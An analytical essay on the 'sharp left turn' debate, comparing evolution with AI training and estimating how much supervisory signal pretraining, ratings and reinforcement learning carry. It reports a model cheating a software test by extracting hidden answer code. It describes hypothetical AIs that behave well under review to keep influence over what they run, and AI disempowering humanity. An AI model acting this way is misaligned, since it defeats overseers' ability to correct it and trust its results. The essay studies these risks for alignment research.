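Ngo gives a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case, that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills. He gives 40% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills aren't very useful to an animal without human-level intelligence and social ability. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts 1/(1 − p) links on average, counting the one that fails. That is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The value of culture could therefore rise sharply for a species whose abilities improved smoothly, even if selection hadn't neglected anything. Ngo thinks AI capabilities might increase quickly for a similar reason.

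People also overlook things, and Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He asks whether anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted that chimpanzees could gain hugely from it, and suspects not. Developers might also know which ability they want but be unable to train for it directly. They would then train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the rest follows. Their training process could therefore neglect an ability for much the same reason that evolution did, whatever the developers were aiming for. This seems to me the weakest point in Christiano's argument, because it relies on developers' aims even though they can train only on what they can score.

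### Which innovation mattered?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Parents teach, their young imitate them, mothers shape the environment in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit particularly emphasises mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex are mirror neurons. If monkeys already had so much machinery for copying their parents, and copying was so valuable, it is suspicious that such a large gain remained unused.

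One of Kulveit's readers replied that these channels are far weaker than speech, since imitation, for instance, transmits how to do something but not why it works. The reader suggested that Pope could claim that no generation improves on what the previous one learned, instead of claiming that each generation's learning is lost. This also deals with the chimpanzee problem, but it changes the comparison with AI, which now depends on whether AI systems can build on what they have learned by themselves, as well as on whether developers preserve it.

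Kulveit suggests that culture was a new evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and change as they pass between brains. He compares its start to an epidemic, which grows only if each case causes more than one further case. Suppose 100 people know a song. If each of them teaches it to 1.1 others on average before forgetting it, about 670 people will know it after 20 rounds, compared with about 12 if the average is 0.9. A small change in the rate of transmission can determine whether an idea dies out or spreads, and an idea that spreads can accumulate improvements.

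Kulveit imagines a world where the first creature to repeat a certain string of 128 bits gains a magic spell and a 50% advantage in fitness. Its ancestors might have been able to transmit 128 bits but never happened on the right ones. Sudden jumps are much more likely if culture began in a way like this than if a narrow channel gradually widened, and Kulveit thinks nobody knows enough about early culture to say which is closer to the truth. Pope's argument begins "if we understand the mechanism", and Kulveit denies that we do.

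There may also have been more than one jump. Yefreitor, a reader of Pope's essay, pointed to two. The first was behavioural modernity, when people supposedly began to act in recognisably modern ways and became far more capable than other hominins. The second was the Neolithic revolution, when farming societies became far more capable than other human groups. Pope's account may explain the first, but people already had culture before they farmed, so an end to the loss of learning can't simply explain the second as well. Yefreitor suspected that the explanation has more to do with human intelligence in general, in which case something similar might happen with AI.

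Pope could reply that farming supported more people, and that larger populations discover more and lose less of what they know. This would preserve his mechanism, but it would also mean that the overhang was released in stages over tens of thousands of years, and that further stages could follow. The first jump is also doubtful. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, some archaeologists increasingly believe that there was no sweeping transformation to behavioural modernity in our species' recent past, and that people in Africa had the capacity for widely varied behaviour very early. If they are right, neither Pope nor his critics should rely heavily on a single dramatic moment.

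### Is the human jump evidence at all?

Pope reads Soares as saying that the jump in human capabilities was nearly certain if general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns and nearly impossible if they don't, which would make the jump very strong evidence that they do. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because evolution's peculiar wastefulness was enough to cause it, so he doesn't count it as evidence for either side.

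Kulveit's doubts affect how confident anyone can be that the jump was certain to happen with or without general features. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of Pope's mechanism and thinks that, if it is wrong, a jump without general features was next to impossible. For this reader, the probability of the jump was about 1 with general features and 0.7 without them. The fact that the jump happened therefore multiplies the odds of general features by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises a starting probability of 20% to about 26%.

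Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a history in which civilisation developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who saw this would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more. Pope answered that the imagined world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how capabilities grow.

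Both of them can be right about the logic. If a quiet history would have been reassuring, its absence is at least slightly worrying, and how worrying depends on how likely a quiet history was. Someone as confident as Pope that a quiet history was unlikely can treat the effect as practically zero. I don't think we know enough about early culture to be that confident, so "weak evidence" seems more accurate than "no evidence".

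### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people will build advanced AI. He compares the human genome to code a programmer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. He then tells a story that keeps the facts about humans but leaves out natural selection.

Ev is a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as pain to keep them from injuring themselves and a taste for sugar to get them to eat. She tests her design in the Africa of that time, adjusts it until the people behave well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

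Much of what humans now do would have been hard to predict from the drives evolution gave them. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some dislike their innate drives and take drugs to suppress their hunger or improve their attention. The drive to explore, which evolved for the local landscape, now keeps people indoors playing video games. Byrnes notices a drift over time towards reward hacking, or getting a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ice cream and social media, for example, satisfy human drives more directly than anything that existed when those drives evolved.

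Evolution did not make people want genetic fitness itself. This hardly mattered in the ancestral environment, where people's drives led to behaviour that roughly promoted fitness. It mattered much more once people could remake their surroundings. Byrnes points out that if people wanted fitness for its own sake, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

The story avoids Pope's main objection because Ev isn't a slow selection process and her surprise doesn't depend on a sudden end to the loss of learning. Byrnes is confident that if she left again today and came back in another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked, even though the change from no science to some science is long past. People would have kept creating new situations for themselves, because they can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely.

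One reply is that Ev is rather stupid and that AI developers could foresee more than she did. Byrnes hopes so, but he thinks much of the apparent predictability comes from hindsight. An AI system that invents new technology will have options its developers never considered, which makes its choices hard to predict.

A stronger reply is that developers have tools that Ev didn't use. They can test a system before releasing it. Byrnes favours testing but doubts it can give much assurance, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour, and can even observe his own mind from the inside, yet is still radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the future. He gives more weight to supervising systems while they run. Ev spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus while people did whatever they liked, and developers can surely watch their systems more closely than that.

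This shifts the question from generations to supervision. Pope thinks the problem with evolution is that it wasted so much learning, whereas Ev's problem in the story is that she was absent. Of Pope's conditions, the story therefore keeps the third, a learner running without supervision, which is also what Hallgren means by slack.

If Ev had instead come back every 20 years, she would have had 5,000 chances to adjust her design, and might have strengthened the desire for children when contraception became reliable. More frequent visits would have let her respond sooner, but she would still have needed to recognise which changes mattered, and nothing would have looked wrong on the visit after somebody invented writing.

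Byrnes's story is fiction built from the same single case everyone else uses, so we can't use it to estimate how often designed learners surprise their designers. But it does answer the narrower objection that natural selection is too strange to compare with AI developers. With an intelligent designer in place of natural selection, the human record still looks like a warning about leaving a learner alone.

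### Did humans depart from evolution's "goal"?

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Soares argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they didn't start eating or having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they will fight anyone who tries to take away the pleasure of good food. On Soares's account, the apes' behaviour had looked aligned with fitness only because they had few other options.

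Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and on this measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He argues that condoms are a design detail and that only the score matters. If intelligence usually led to disaster by evolution's standards, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that became too clever to reproduce, and he knows of none. He acknowledges one complication, which is that nobody would be here to discuss the question if human ancestors had failed in this way.

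Cannell also thinks evolution had several safeguards. Individuals can fail to reproduce without harming the species, and some people do consciously want many descendants. If the other mechanisms began to fail too often, those people's genes would become more common.

His readers disputed the measure. One objected that natural selection increases the share of the population that carries a particular gene, not the total number of genes, and that the share can rise while the total falls. Suppose families with a certain gene raise 0.2 more children than families without it, but the gene lowers everybody's fertility as it spreads. When the gene is rare, carriers raise 2.2 children and everyone else raises 2.0. When everybody has it, they all raise 1.7, too few to replace two parents. Carriers raise more children than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene takes over while the population shrinks.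 By this standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing, however many humans there are.

Cannell replied that selection between groups works against genes like this one, and that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. The critic answered that selection between groups is much weaker, and that it is too easy to claim, after seeing an extreme result, that the process was optimising for it.

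Another reader pointed out that the world fertility rate was still 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable. Groups that have few children will shrink, and groups that have many will replace them. Someone else replied that this correction takes several generations, and that culture may change faster than selection can act. This delay leaves slack, because evolution does respond when people stop having children, but perhaps too slowly to have much control over what they do.

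In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace also thinks humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection". Byrnes summarises her case and Cannell's as being that humans have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through the universe. A critic in the comments thought this confused the survival of a group with the fitness of an individual. They added that if the argument works, it shows that AI will eventually be very good at surviving, not that it will do what people want. I find this convincing, because natural selection in Grace's broad sense succeeds whenever something persists, but developers want particular things from an AI system, and a system could last for millions of years without providing any of them.

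Cannell's argument is stronger if the feared outcome is total failure. Soares and other pessimists expect a misaligned AI to leave nothing of value, and humans have so far done nothing that bad to the spread of their genes. Humans may therefore be a poor example of catastrophe but still a good example of a learner that doesn't adopt the objective that shaped it. That failure to adopt the objective is closer to what Soares claims about how alignment generalises, but people fear it because it could end in catastrophe.

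Kaj Sotala and Pope question whether the comparison makes sense. Sotala argues, as his title puts it, that genetic fitness is "a measure of selection strength, not the selection target". Selection gave people particular drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which they still have and act on. By that standard, little has gone wrong. Byrnes accepts that the drives are intact, but thinks this misses how wildly modern life differs from anything one could have predicted when those drives evolved.

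Pope objects that humans were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Each person learns from scratch and keeps learning throughout life. A hunter who grew up on honey and a child who grows up on ice cream come from two training runs with different data. We should expect them to behave differently, and the difference doesn't show how a single trained system behaves in unfamiliar situations.

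This is a good objection to treating contraception as a simple failure to generalise, but Mowshowitz doesn't find it comforting. If values depend so heavily on the details of training, they could change each time developers train a more capable system on new data. The objection is also weaker for an AI that keeps learning after release, because such a system would generate its own new data, much as humanity did.

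Byrnes doesn't think anyone can say whether Ev, a fictional character, should be pleased. If people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that was immune to cancer, she might not mind, or she might regard it as a catastrophe. It depends on what she originally wanted, which readers can decide for themselves. The same question about natural selection has no clearer answer, because natural selection never intended anything. AI developers do have intentions, so they can meaningfully ask whether a system has departed from them, and they could try to find out while the system is still learning.

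## Why does it matter whether slack exists, is used or can be used?

A commenter on Hallgren's *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* separated three claims that someone worried about slack may be making. The commenter suggested that, at any point in the debate, either side could ask whether the other means that there is much or little slack (room for a learner between corrections), that "we" are willing or unwilling to use it, or that "we" are able or unable to use it.

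Showing that slack exists doesn't show that it can be used or is used. A taxi driver whose licensing office reviews him once a year has plenty of slack, but he may not know the town well enough to invent a detour, or he may know several and never take one.

The reader also thinks the amount of slack is "not a crux". In the reader's account, a lot of slack would make Christiano and Pope concede, but they don't think there is a lot. A small amount would not be nearly enough to satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because for them the issue is "whether humanity can and will do something with that slack."

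### Who would use it?

The reader doesn't explain who "we" are. It could be the learner itself, the developers who train it, or the people who oversee it.

Hallgren's definition supports reading the learner as the one who uses the slack, since it describes the inner process's room to act. An AI system would use its slack by developing new abilities or aims between corrections. This reading fits the reader's remark about Christiano and Pope, who would have reason to worry if AI systems had a lot of unsupervised room. It also partly explains the word "humanity", because humans were the learner in the evolutionary story. But the reader writes about what humanity "can and will" do, and humans have already invented contraception, so whether they will is not in question. "We" would also have to mean AI systems, which is an odd way to refer to them.

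The word "we" makes more sense if it refers to developers. Slack would then mean a resource overhang, and the question would be whether AI companies can find and will take the unclaimed gains, which Pope calls "free energy". Both of the reader's remarks make sense on this reading. A large overhang would damage Pope's argument, and also Christiano's, which relies on developers having already made the easy improvements. A small overhang wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares if a single remaining improvement were enough and some company was sure to make it. The drawback of this reading is that it departs from Hallgren's definition of slack.

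If "we" are the overseers, the slack they use is their chance to correct a system before it is too late. This reading fits "can and will do something", which sounds like a question about whether humanity will act, but it reverses the logic of the rest of the comment. Plenty of time to act would reassure Christiano and Pope, not make them concede, and having little time would hardly make Yudkowsky and Soares optimists. "Slack" would have to mean room for the system to drift in one place and room for overseers to correct it in another.

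The developers therefore fit the comment best. The overseers still matter, because the two camps disagree about them. Byrnes traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, illustrates the more hopeful assumption. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, since people can deliberately shape the result. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be so across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

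*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, makes a similar comparison on the grounds that breeders choose their animals' environments, much as developers choose the text a model learns from. Natural selection had no such control. The comparison can't show that AI developers will use that control well, and Christiano's example assumes that someone careful is in charge throughout.

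What counts as willingness also depends on who or what uses the slack, and for a learner it is a matter of motive. Many people, for example, have slack and leave much of it unused. Joe Carlsmith's *On “slack” in training* notes that they could plausibly get more reward by pursuing their own pleasure more directly, but that the process that rewards them puts little pressure on them to do so.

Developers' willingness to leave slack is largely commercial. Byrnes observes that an AI chief executive must be able to keep working out new things in new fields, which its makers can't predict. A company that wants such a product therefore has a reason to leave it some slack.

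Whether overseers are willing to act is a political question. Byrnes's example is research on dangerous viruses, which he thinks poses a risk of catastrophic leaks far out of proportion to its benefits. Governments often fund this research, rather than trying to stop it and failing for lack of skill. In 2019 Christiano thought there was a 50-50 chance that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very high stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence.

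### Which combinations are dangerous?

A hypothetical AI system dispatches a town's taxis and sets their fares. It keeps learning while it works, and engineers review what it has learned. In the table, the learner is the one that uses slack, and being able to use it means that the system could make its own discoveries and build on them if nobody intervened.

| Slack exists? | Able to use it? | Using it? | The dispatch system | Threat |
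|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Between yearly reviews, it invents new fare schemes and builds on the ones that work | Present, if its aims differ from the engineers' |
| Yes | Yes | No | It could invent such schemes but has no motive to | Latent, because its motives could change before the next review |
| Yes | No | No | It runs for a year unsupervised but can only repeat schemes it already has | None until an upgrade gives it the ability |
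| No | Yes | No | It could invent schemes, but engineers examine each change and stop the bad ones | Contained while the engineers keep up and understand what they see |
| No | No | No | It repeats old schemes under constant review | None of this kind |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers. The table omits the three in which the system uses slack that doesn't exist or that it can't use.

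Even in the top row, using slack isn't harmful in itself. The system might spend the year finding ways to get passengers home sooner, which is what the engineers wanted. A sharp left turn also requires the system's alignment to fail.

For developers, the dangerous combination is different. If large gains are available that companies could take but haven't, somebody may later take them all at once, whereas taking them early would make progress more gradual. Christiano similarly thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by using up the free energy that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

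Overseers protect people by using their chances to correct an AI system, and the worst case is that they have a chance and don't take it. Byrnes expects roughly this. He guesses that the transition to AI systems that can keep making discoveries by themselves will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and that people will squander the time. Unlike an overseer's unused chance to act, an AI system's unused room to drift is not yet doing any harm.

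### What one answer reveals about the others

If the engineers review the dispatch system only once a year, they know that it has a lot of slack, but not whether the system can use that slack. If the system invents an excellent fare scheme in a laboratory test, that is evidence of its ability, but the test doesn't show how closely anyone will monitor the system in deployment.

Observed use is more informative. If the system has already introduced a successful scheme that nobody approved, it had the ability to do so and at least some room. The room may have been small, though, and the ability may not extend beyond fares.

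It also matters whether developers or the models themselves use the slack. In a discussion under his review, Byrnes said that language models had improved over the previous six months only because people had given them more layers, new data and new training methods. If so, the developers had used the available gains, and the improvement was not evidence that the models could improve by themselves. By contrast, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains and no outside upgrades.

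It is much harder to draw conclusions when nobody sees slack being used. The system may lack the ability, but it may also lack room, motive or time. An observer could have watched the people of 100,000 years ago for thousands of years without seeing anything like a rocket. Those people couldn't have built one right away, but they could eventually do so without anybody redesigning them. This slower kind of ability is the one to worry about if a learner will run for a long time.

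One of Byrnes's readers was more optimistic, because developers gain experience with each generation of models and progress seems fairly gradual. Byrnes answered that the sharp left turn hasn't happened yet, so observing earlier systems can't settle how alignment will fare during it. The reader replied that if progress is continuous, a turn without any warning would be surprising. In effect, they disagree about whether a system that will later use its slack fully would first be caught using a little of it.

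Christiano argues that gradient descent selects strongly against systems that hold back, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things. He therefore expects early signs. Before any system can design molecular machines, he expects an earlier one to have done something slightly less impressive.

How much the absence of such signs should count depends on how reliably training would reveal the ability. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that their system has some ability, and that a system without it could never appear to have it. If training would reveal the ability 90% of the time, seeing no sign of it lowers the probability to about 9%. If training would reveal it 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

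Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that training rewards, and training does not reward the dispatch system for revealing which fares it would set if the reviews stopped. Close supervision can also hide the answer, because if every fare has been reviewed, there is no record of what the system does without review. Good behaviour when slack is small is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when it has more.

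An increase in ability can also create slack. Hallgren suggests that a system capable of recursive self-improvement would generate immense slack relative to its human supervisors. The same could happen more slowly at the taxi company. Suppose the engineers can examine 100 changes a week and the system makes 80, so they examine them all. If the system improves and makes 400 a week, they will miss at least 300. An estimate of slack can therefore become outdated just because the learner has improved.

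### Is the amount of slack really no crux?

LessWrong's *double crux*, which describes a technique for resolving disagreements, defines a crux as a fact that would change a person's overall conclusion if they changed their mind about it. A double crux is a crux for both parties. In its example, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes it has crocodiles and the other doesn't. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles.

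By these definitions, the amount of slack is a crux for Christiano and Pope on the reader's own account. It isn't one for Yudkowsky and Soares, so the reader should have said that it is not a double crux.

A learner running without supervision is only one of the three conditions that Pope gives for a repeat of the human jump, so if AI systems turned out to have a lot of room to drift, he could still rely on the other two. A large overhang would weaken his case more, but he already accepts that AI could advance quickly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out its own training data, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to keep working in both cases. He considers the training-data route riskier, because strange feedback loops could take a system away from human-compatible values, but he still thinks the risk is manageable. A lot of slack might therefore convince him that capabilities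 could jump, but not that alignment would fail.

Christiano's position depends more directly on slack. He doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI would require alignment to survive one drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. If systems instead grew for long periods without correction, that argument would fail. But it isn't obvious what he would be conceding, because he already thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He disagrees with Yudkowsky's confidence and expectation of sharp gains.

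Whether a small amount of slack should reassure Yudkowsky and Soares depends on which gap is small. Suppose engineers check every fare as soon as the dispatch system sets it. If the system's main goal is to keep its influence over the town's taxis, it will set the fares they like, and they will never find anything to correct. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about this danger. He thinks that, at some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

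Cutting the delay further would not help. But the system in this example still has a lot of informational slack, since the engineers would give the same approval whether it had its actual motive or the one they wanted. If their feedback differed between the two motives and could also change the motive, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose much of their argument, though they could still doubt whether the engineers were correcting the system towards anything good. So the reader is right if slack means only delay, but if it also includes the informational and causal gaps, the amount of slack comes much closer to being a double crux.

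Timing also matters, because Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what will happen with systems far more capable than their overseers. They could accept that today's systems have little slack and still expect the turn. A better double crux may be whether people will keep all three gaps small once AI systems can exploit them. Soares ought to be more hopeful if he is convinced that they will, while good evidence that they won't ought to worry Christiano and perhaps Pope. The question is partly technical and partly political, and Christiano is already close to Yudkowsky on the political part. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

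## How much slack do current AI training methods leave?

Slack varies widely between training methods. In pretraining, where a language model learns to predict human text, the model gets a correction for almost every word. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, it may write several novels' worth of text before it gets a single pass or fail. Developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since about 2024, so slack has probably grown. Hallgren wrote in January 2025 that modern machine learning leaves very little slack, and he was right about pretraining. But Byrnes had asked him about o1, an early product of the greater focus on reinforcement learning.

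Hallgren's three gaps suggest comparing training methods by how much a model computes between outside signals, how much information each signal can carry, and which of the model's computations the signal changes.

### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, it predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with what the human author wrote. The model makes one forward pass, or run through its layers, between one such outside signal and the next. The algorithm usually pools the errors from many passages before it changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), but every prediction contributes its own error.

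Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much information each token supplies. Models have vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so picking one takes about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once a model has learned which tokens are common, and to about 3 once it can also use the context, as it can for most of training. Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. He assumes that it has a trillion parameters, which could hold about 30 trillion bits, and that it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token.

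Gradient descent traces each prediction error back through every layer, so the correction reaches the computations that caused it. The model also can't build on its mistakes, because each prediction starts from the human text rather than from the model's previous prediction. This is like training a taxi driver with an inspector who names the right road at every junction and moves the car there whenever the trainee chooses another.

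### Human ratings

Developers commonly fine-tune pretrained models on human ratings. Typically, the model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. Each answer may run to hundreds of tokens, but the choice carries at most one bit. Ranking four answers would carry at most about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24), because there are 24 possible orders.

Ratings are expensive, so developers often train another network, called a reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model on its scores. The reward model can produce many precise scores, but they contain no more information about the raters than the raters supplied. If people make 100,000 comparisons and the reward model then scores ten million answers, the people have still provided at most 100,000 bits. Temporal-difference learning had the same limitation in the ten-street example, where most updates compared one of the trainee's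 guesses with another. A reward model also uses what it learned from human text in pretraining, which helps it score answers unlike those the raters saw, but nobody has checked those scores.

A rating also doesn't show which part of an answer it was based on. If a rater preferred an answer for its confident tone, training strengthens whatever produced the tone along with whatever produced the facts.

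### One bit per attempt

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores the model's whole attempt, for example by comparing its final answer to a maths problem with the known one. How much information a pass or fail carries depends on how predictable it was. If the model passes with probability p, the average is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The formula averages the information from a pass and a fail, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the model passes one time in 100. A pass is then very surprising and carries −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, while a fail is expected and carries only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

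Spreading this over an attempt of 30,000 tokens shows how thin the signal is:

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt, at most | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Ord estimates that a million tokens of pretraining supply about three million bits of information. That is 90,000 times as much as reinforcement learning supplies when the model has an even chance of passing, and over a million times as much as when it passes once in 100 attempts. The assumed reasoning length is realistic for 2025. Ord reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and an update in May 2025 used about 23,000.

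A right-or-wrong signal can carry at most one bit, and it rarely carries that much. Suppose a learner has to find a number between 1 and 1,024. Telling it the number supplies ten bits in one step. If the only reply to a guess is "right" or "wrong", the learner needs about 512 guesses on average, because the first reply is almost certain to be "wrong" and carries about 0.01 bits. If the reply is "higher" or "lower", the learner needs only about ten guesses, because each reply can rule out half of the remaining numbers. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes 60 training runs on a memorisation task of this kind and concludes that the theory holds, but the task is too simple to show much about language models.

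Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) offers better evidence. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. It replaces a grid of weights W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are much smaller grids. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds nearly 17 million numbers, but at rank 1, LoRA's smallest size, B is a single column and A a single row, with 8,192 numbers in total. If reinforcement learning supplies little information, a tiny add-on should be able to store all of it.

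The company tested this on maths problems, and rank-1 LoRA performed as well as training every weight. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes), while the add-on had three million parameters. When the models instead learned from worked examples, which supply information at every token, the smaller add-ons fell behind once they reached their capacity. This contrast supports the information bound, but the small add-ons might also have succeeded because reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills that the model already has.

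A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show which parts of an attempt mattered. In its simplest form, training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including the false starts, and relies on averaging over many attempts to separate good steps from bad ones. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, also point out that a model ends each forward pass by sampling a token, and training can't trace an error back through that choice. Training can make a bad sentence less likely, but it can't work out how an early sentence caused a later mistake.

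Sometimes training doesn't correct the model at all. Thinking Machines Lab used a common method that compares each attempt with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, each one equals the average, so the rewards don't change the weights. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 32 attempts will all fail about 72% of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). At 30,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have written 960,000 tokens without learning anything from the rewards.

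### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by editing files, running programs and reading the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them. If developers trained an agent on tasks of that length and scored only success or failure, they would supply less than one bit of information per million tokens written.

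Developers can narrow this gap by giving marks for partial success. A mark from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it could carry up to 3.5 bits. In principle, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Scoring each stage of the work would provide more information, because the marks would also show roughly where the agent went wrong. However, somebody would need to recognise good work halfway through, and unfinished work is often harder to check than a finished program.

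Before an agent receives its reward, it sees error messages, test results and web pages, which may correct its beliefs hundreds of times in one task. But they rarely show whether it is doing what its developers want. The agent can therefore have little slack in its beliefs about a program and a great deal in how it treats the user's instructions. This resembles Yudkowsky's contrast between feedback about beliefs and feedback about goals, though here the difference comes from where developers place the reward.

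### Self-generated data

A model can also learn from text that it wrote itself, and then its updates can be frequent even when outside correction is rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions of 30,000 tokens each, 500 of them pass a test suite, and the developers train the model to imitate those 500. The training algorithm has a target at each of 15 million tokens, as in pretraining. But the only outside information about the solutions is which ones passed, at most 1,000 bits.

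If the model chooses which solutions to keep, even those bits disappear. It could go through many rounds of writing, judging and imitating with no outside correction, and any mistake in its judgement would carry over into the next round. In AlphaZero's self-play, the rules of chess and Go determined who won each game, but a model that writes and grades its own essays has no such outside check.

Developers also often train one model on another's output. Sheffield and colleagues warn that this can pass dangers from a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor to one whose reasoning looks easy to monitor.

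The methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Computation between outside signals | Most that a signal carries on average | What the correction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One token | About 16 bits at first, about 3 later | The computations behind that prediction |
| Human ratings | One or more whole answers | 1 bit for a choice between two answers | Whole answers, often through a reward model |
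| Verifiable rewards | One attempt, often over 10,000 tokens | 1 bit | The whole attempt, good steps and bad |
| Long agent tasks | Perhaps a million tokens | 1 bit for pass or fail, more for partial marks | The whole attempt, but not any notes the agent has stored |
| Self-generated data | No limit, unless something outside checks the data | 1 bit for each item that passes or fails a check, otherwise none | Every token of the text that the developers keep |

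### Why the bound doesn't measure alignment

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord stresses that a model may fail to use the information it receives, and that some information is much more useful than the rest. A hasty comment on a discussion board may supply hundreds of bits, but its exact wording is hardly ever useful, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always is.

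The ceiling is even less informative about alignment, because it doesn't depend on what the bits are about. Training can give a model a great deal of information without discouraging bad behaviour. Pretraining, for example, rewards accurate prediction of a swindler's next word as much as an honest person's. This keeps the model close to human text, but not necessarily to its developers' intentions.

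A reward can also carry a full bit of information and still reinforce the wrong behaviour. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before OpenAI released it, and found that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. A check that only compared answers would pass that attempt as readily as an honest one. Training on the result would encourage the cheating, and H(p) would not reveal the problem.

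A small amount of information could still change a model's behaviour a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option from a million. In a larger maths experiment, Thinking Machines Lab saw models learn to backtrack and check their own work, whether the lab trained every weight or only a small add-on. If pretraining has already given a model many possible ways of behaving, a few well-chosen bits could switch it to a very different one.

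Ord thinks the low ceiling matters mainly for breadth, because reinforcement learning can take a narrow skill far beyond the human level but transfers poorly. He recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing systems usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another, and that its Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses. He therefore expects fewer surprise abilities in fields that developers haven't trained models for. If he is right, the methods that leave the most slack are also the least likely to produce the broad jump in capabilities that Soares predicts. Ord presents this as a hypothesis, and it concerns what a model learns from rewards, not what it might work out during a long task.

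### What can change between rewards

By Pope's figures, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates between rounds of natural selection. During training, a language model usually makes none between rewards, because only the training algorithm changes its weights.

During the gap, the agent can then keep what it learns in only two places. One is the context, the text it has read and written so far in the task. An agent might discover a shortcut early on, write it down and use it for the remaining hours without any change to its weights. The other is stored memory, such as a file of notes that the agent can reopen in a later task. Without stored memory, whatever the agent worked out is lost when the task ends, except for what the reward happens to reinforce.

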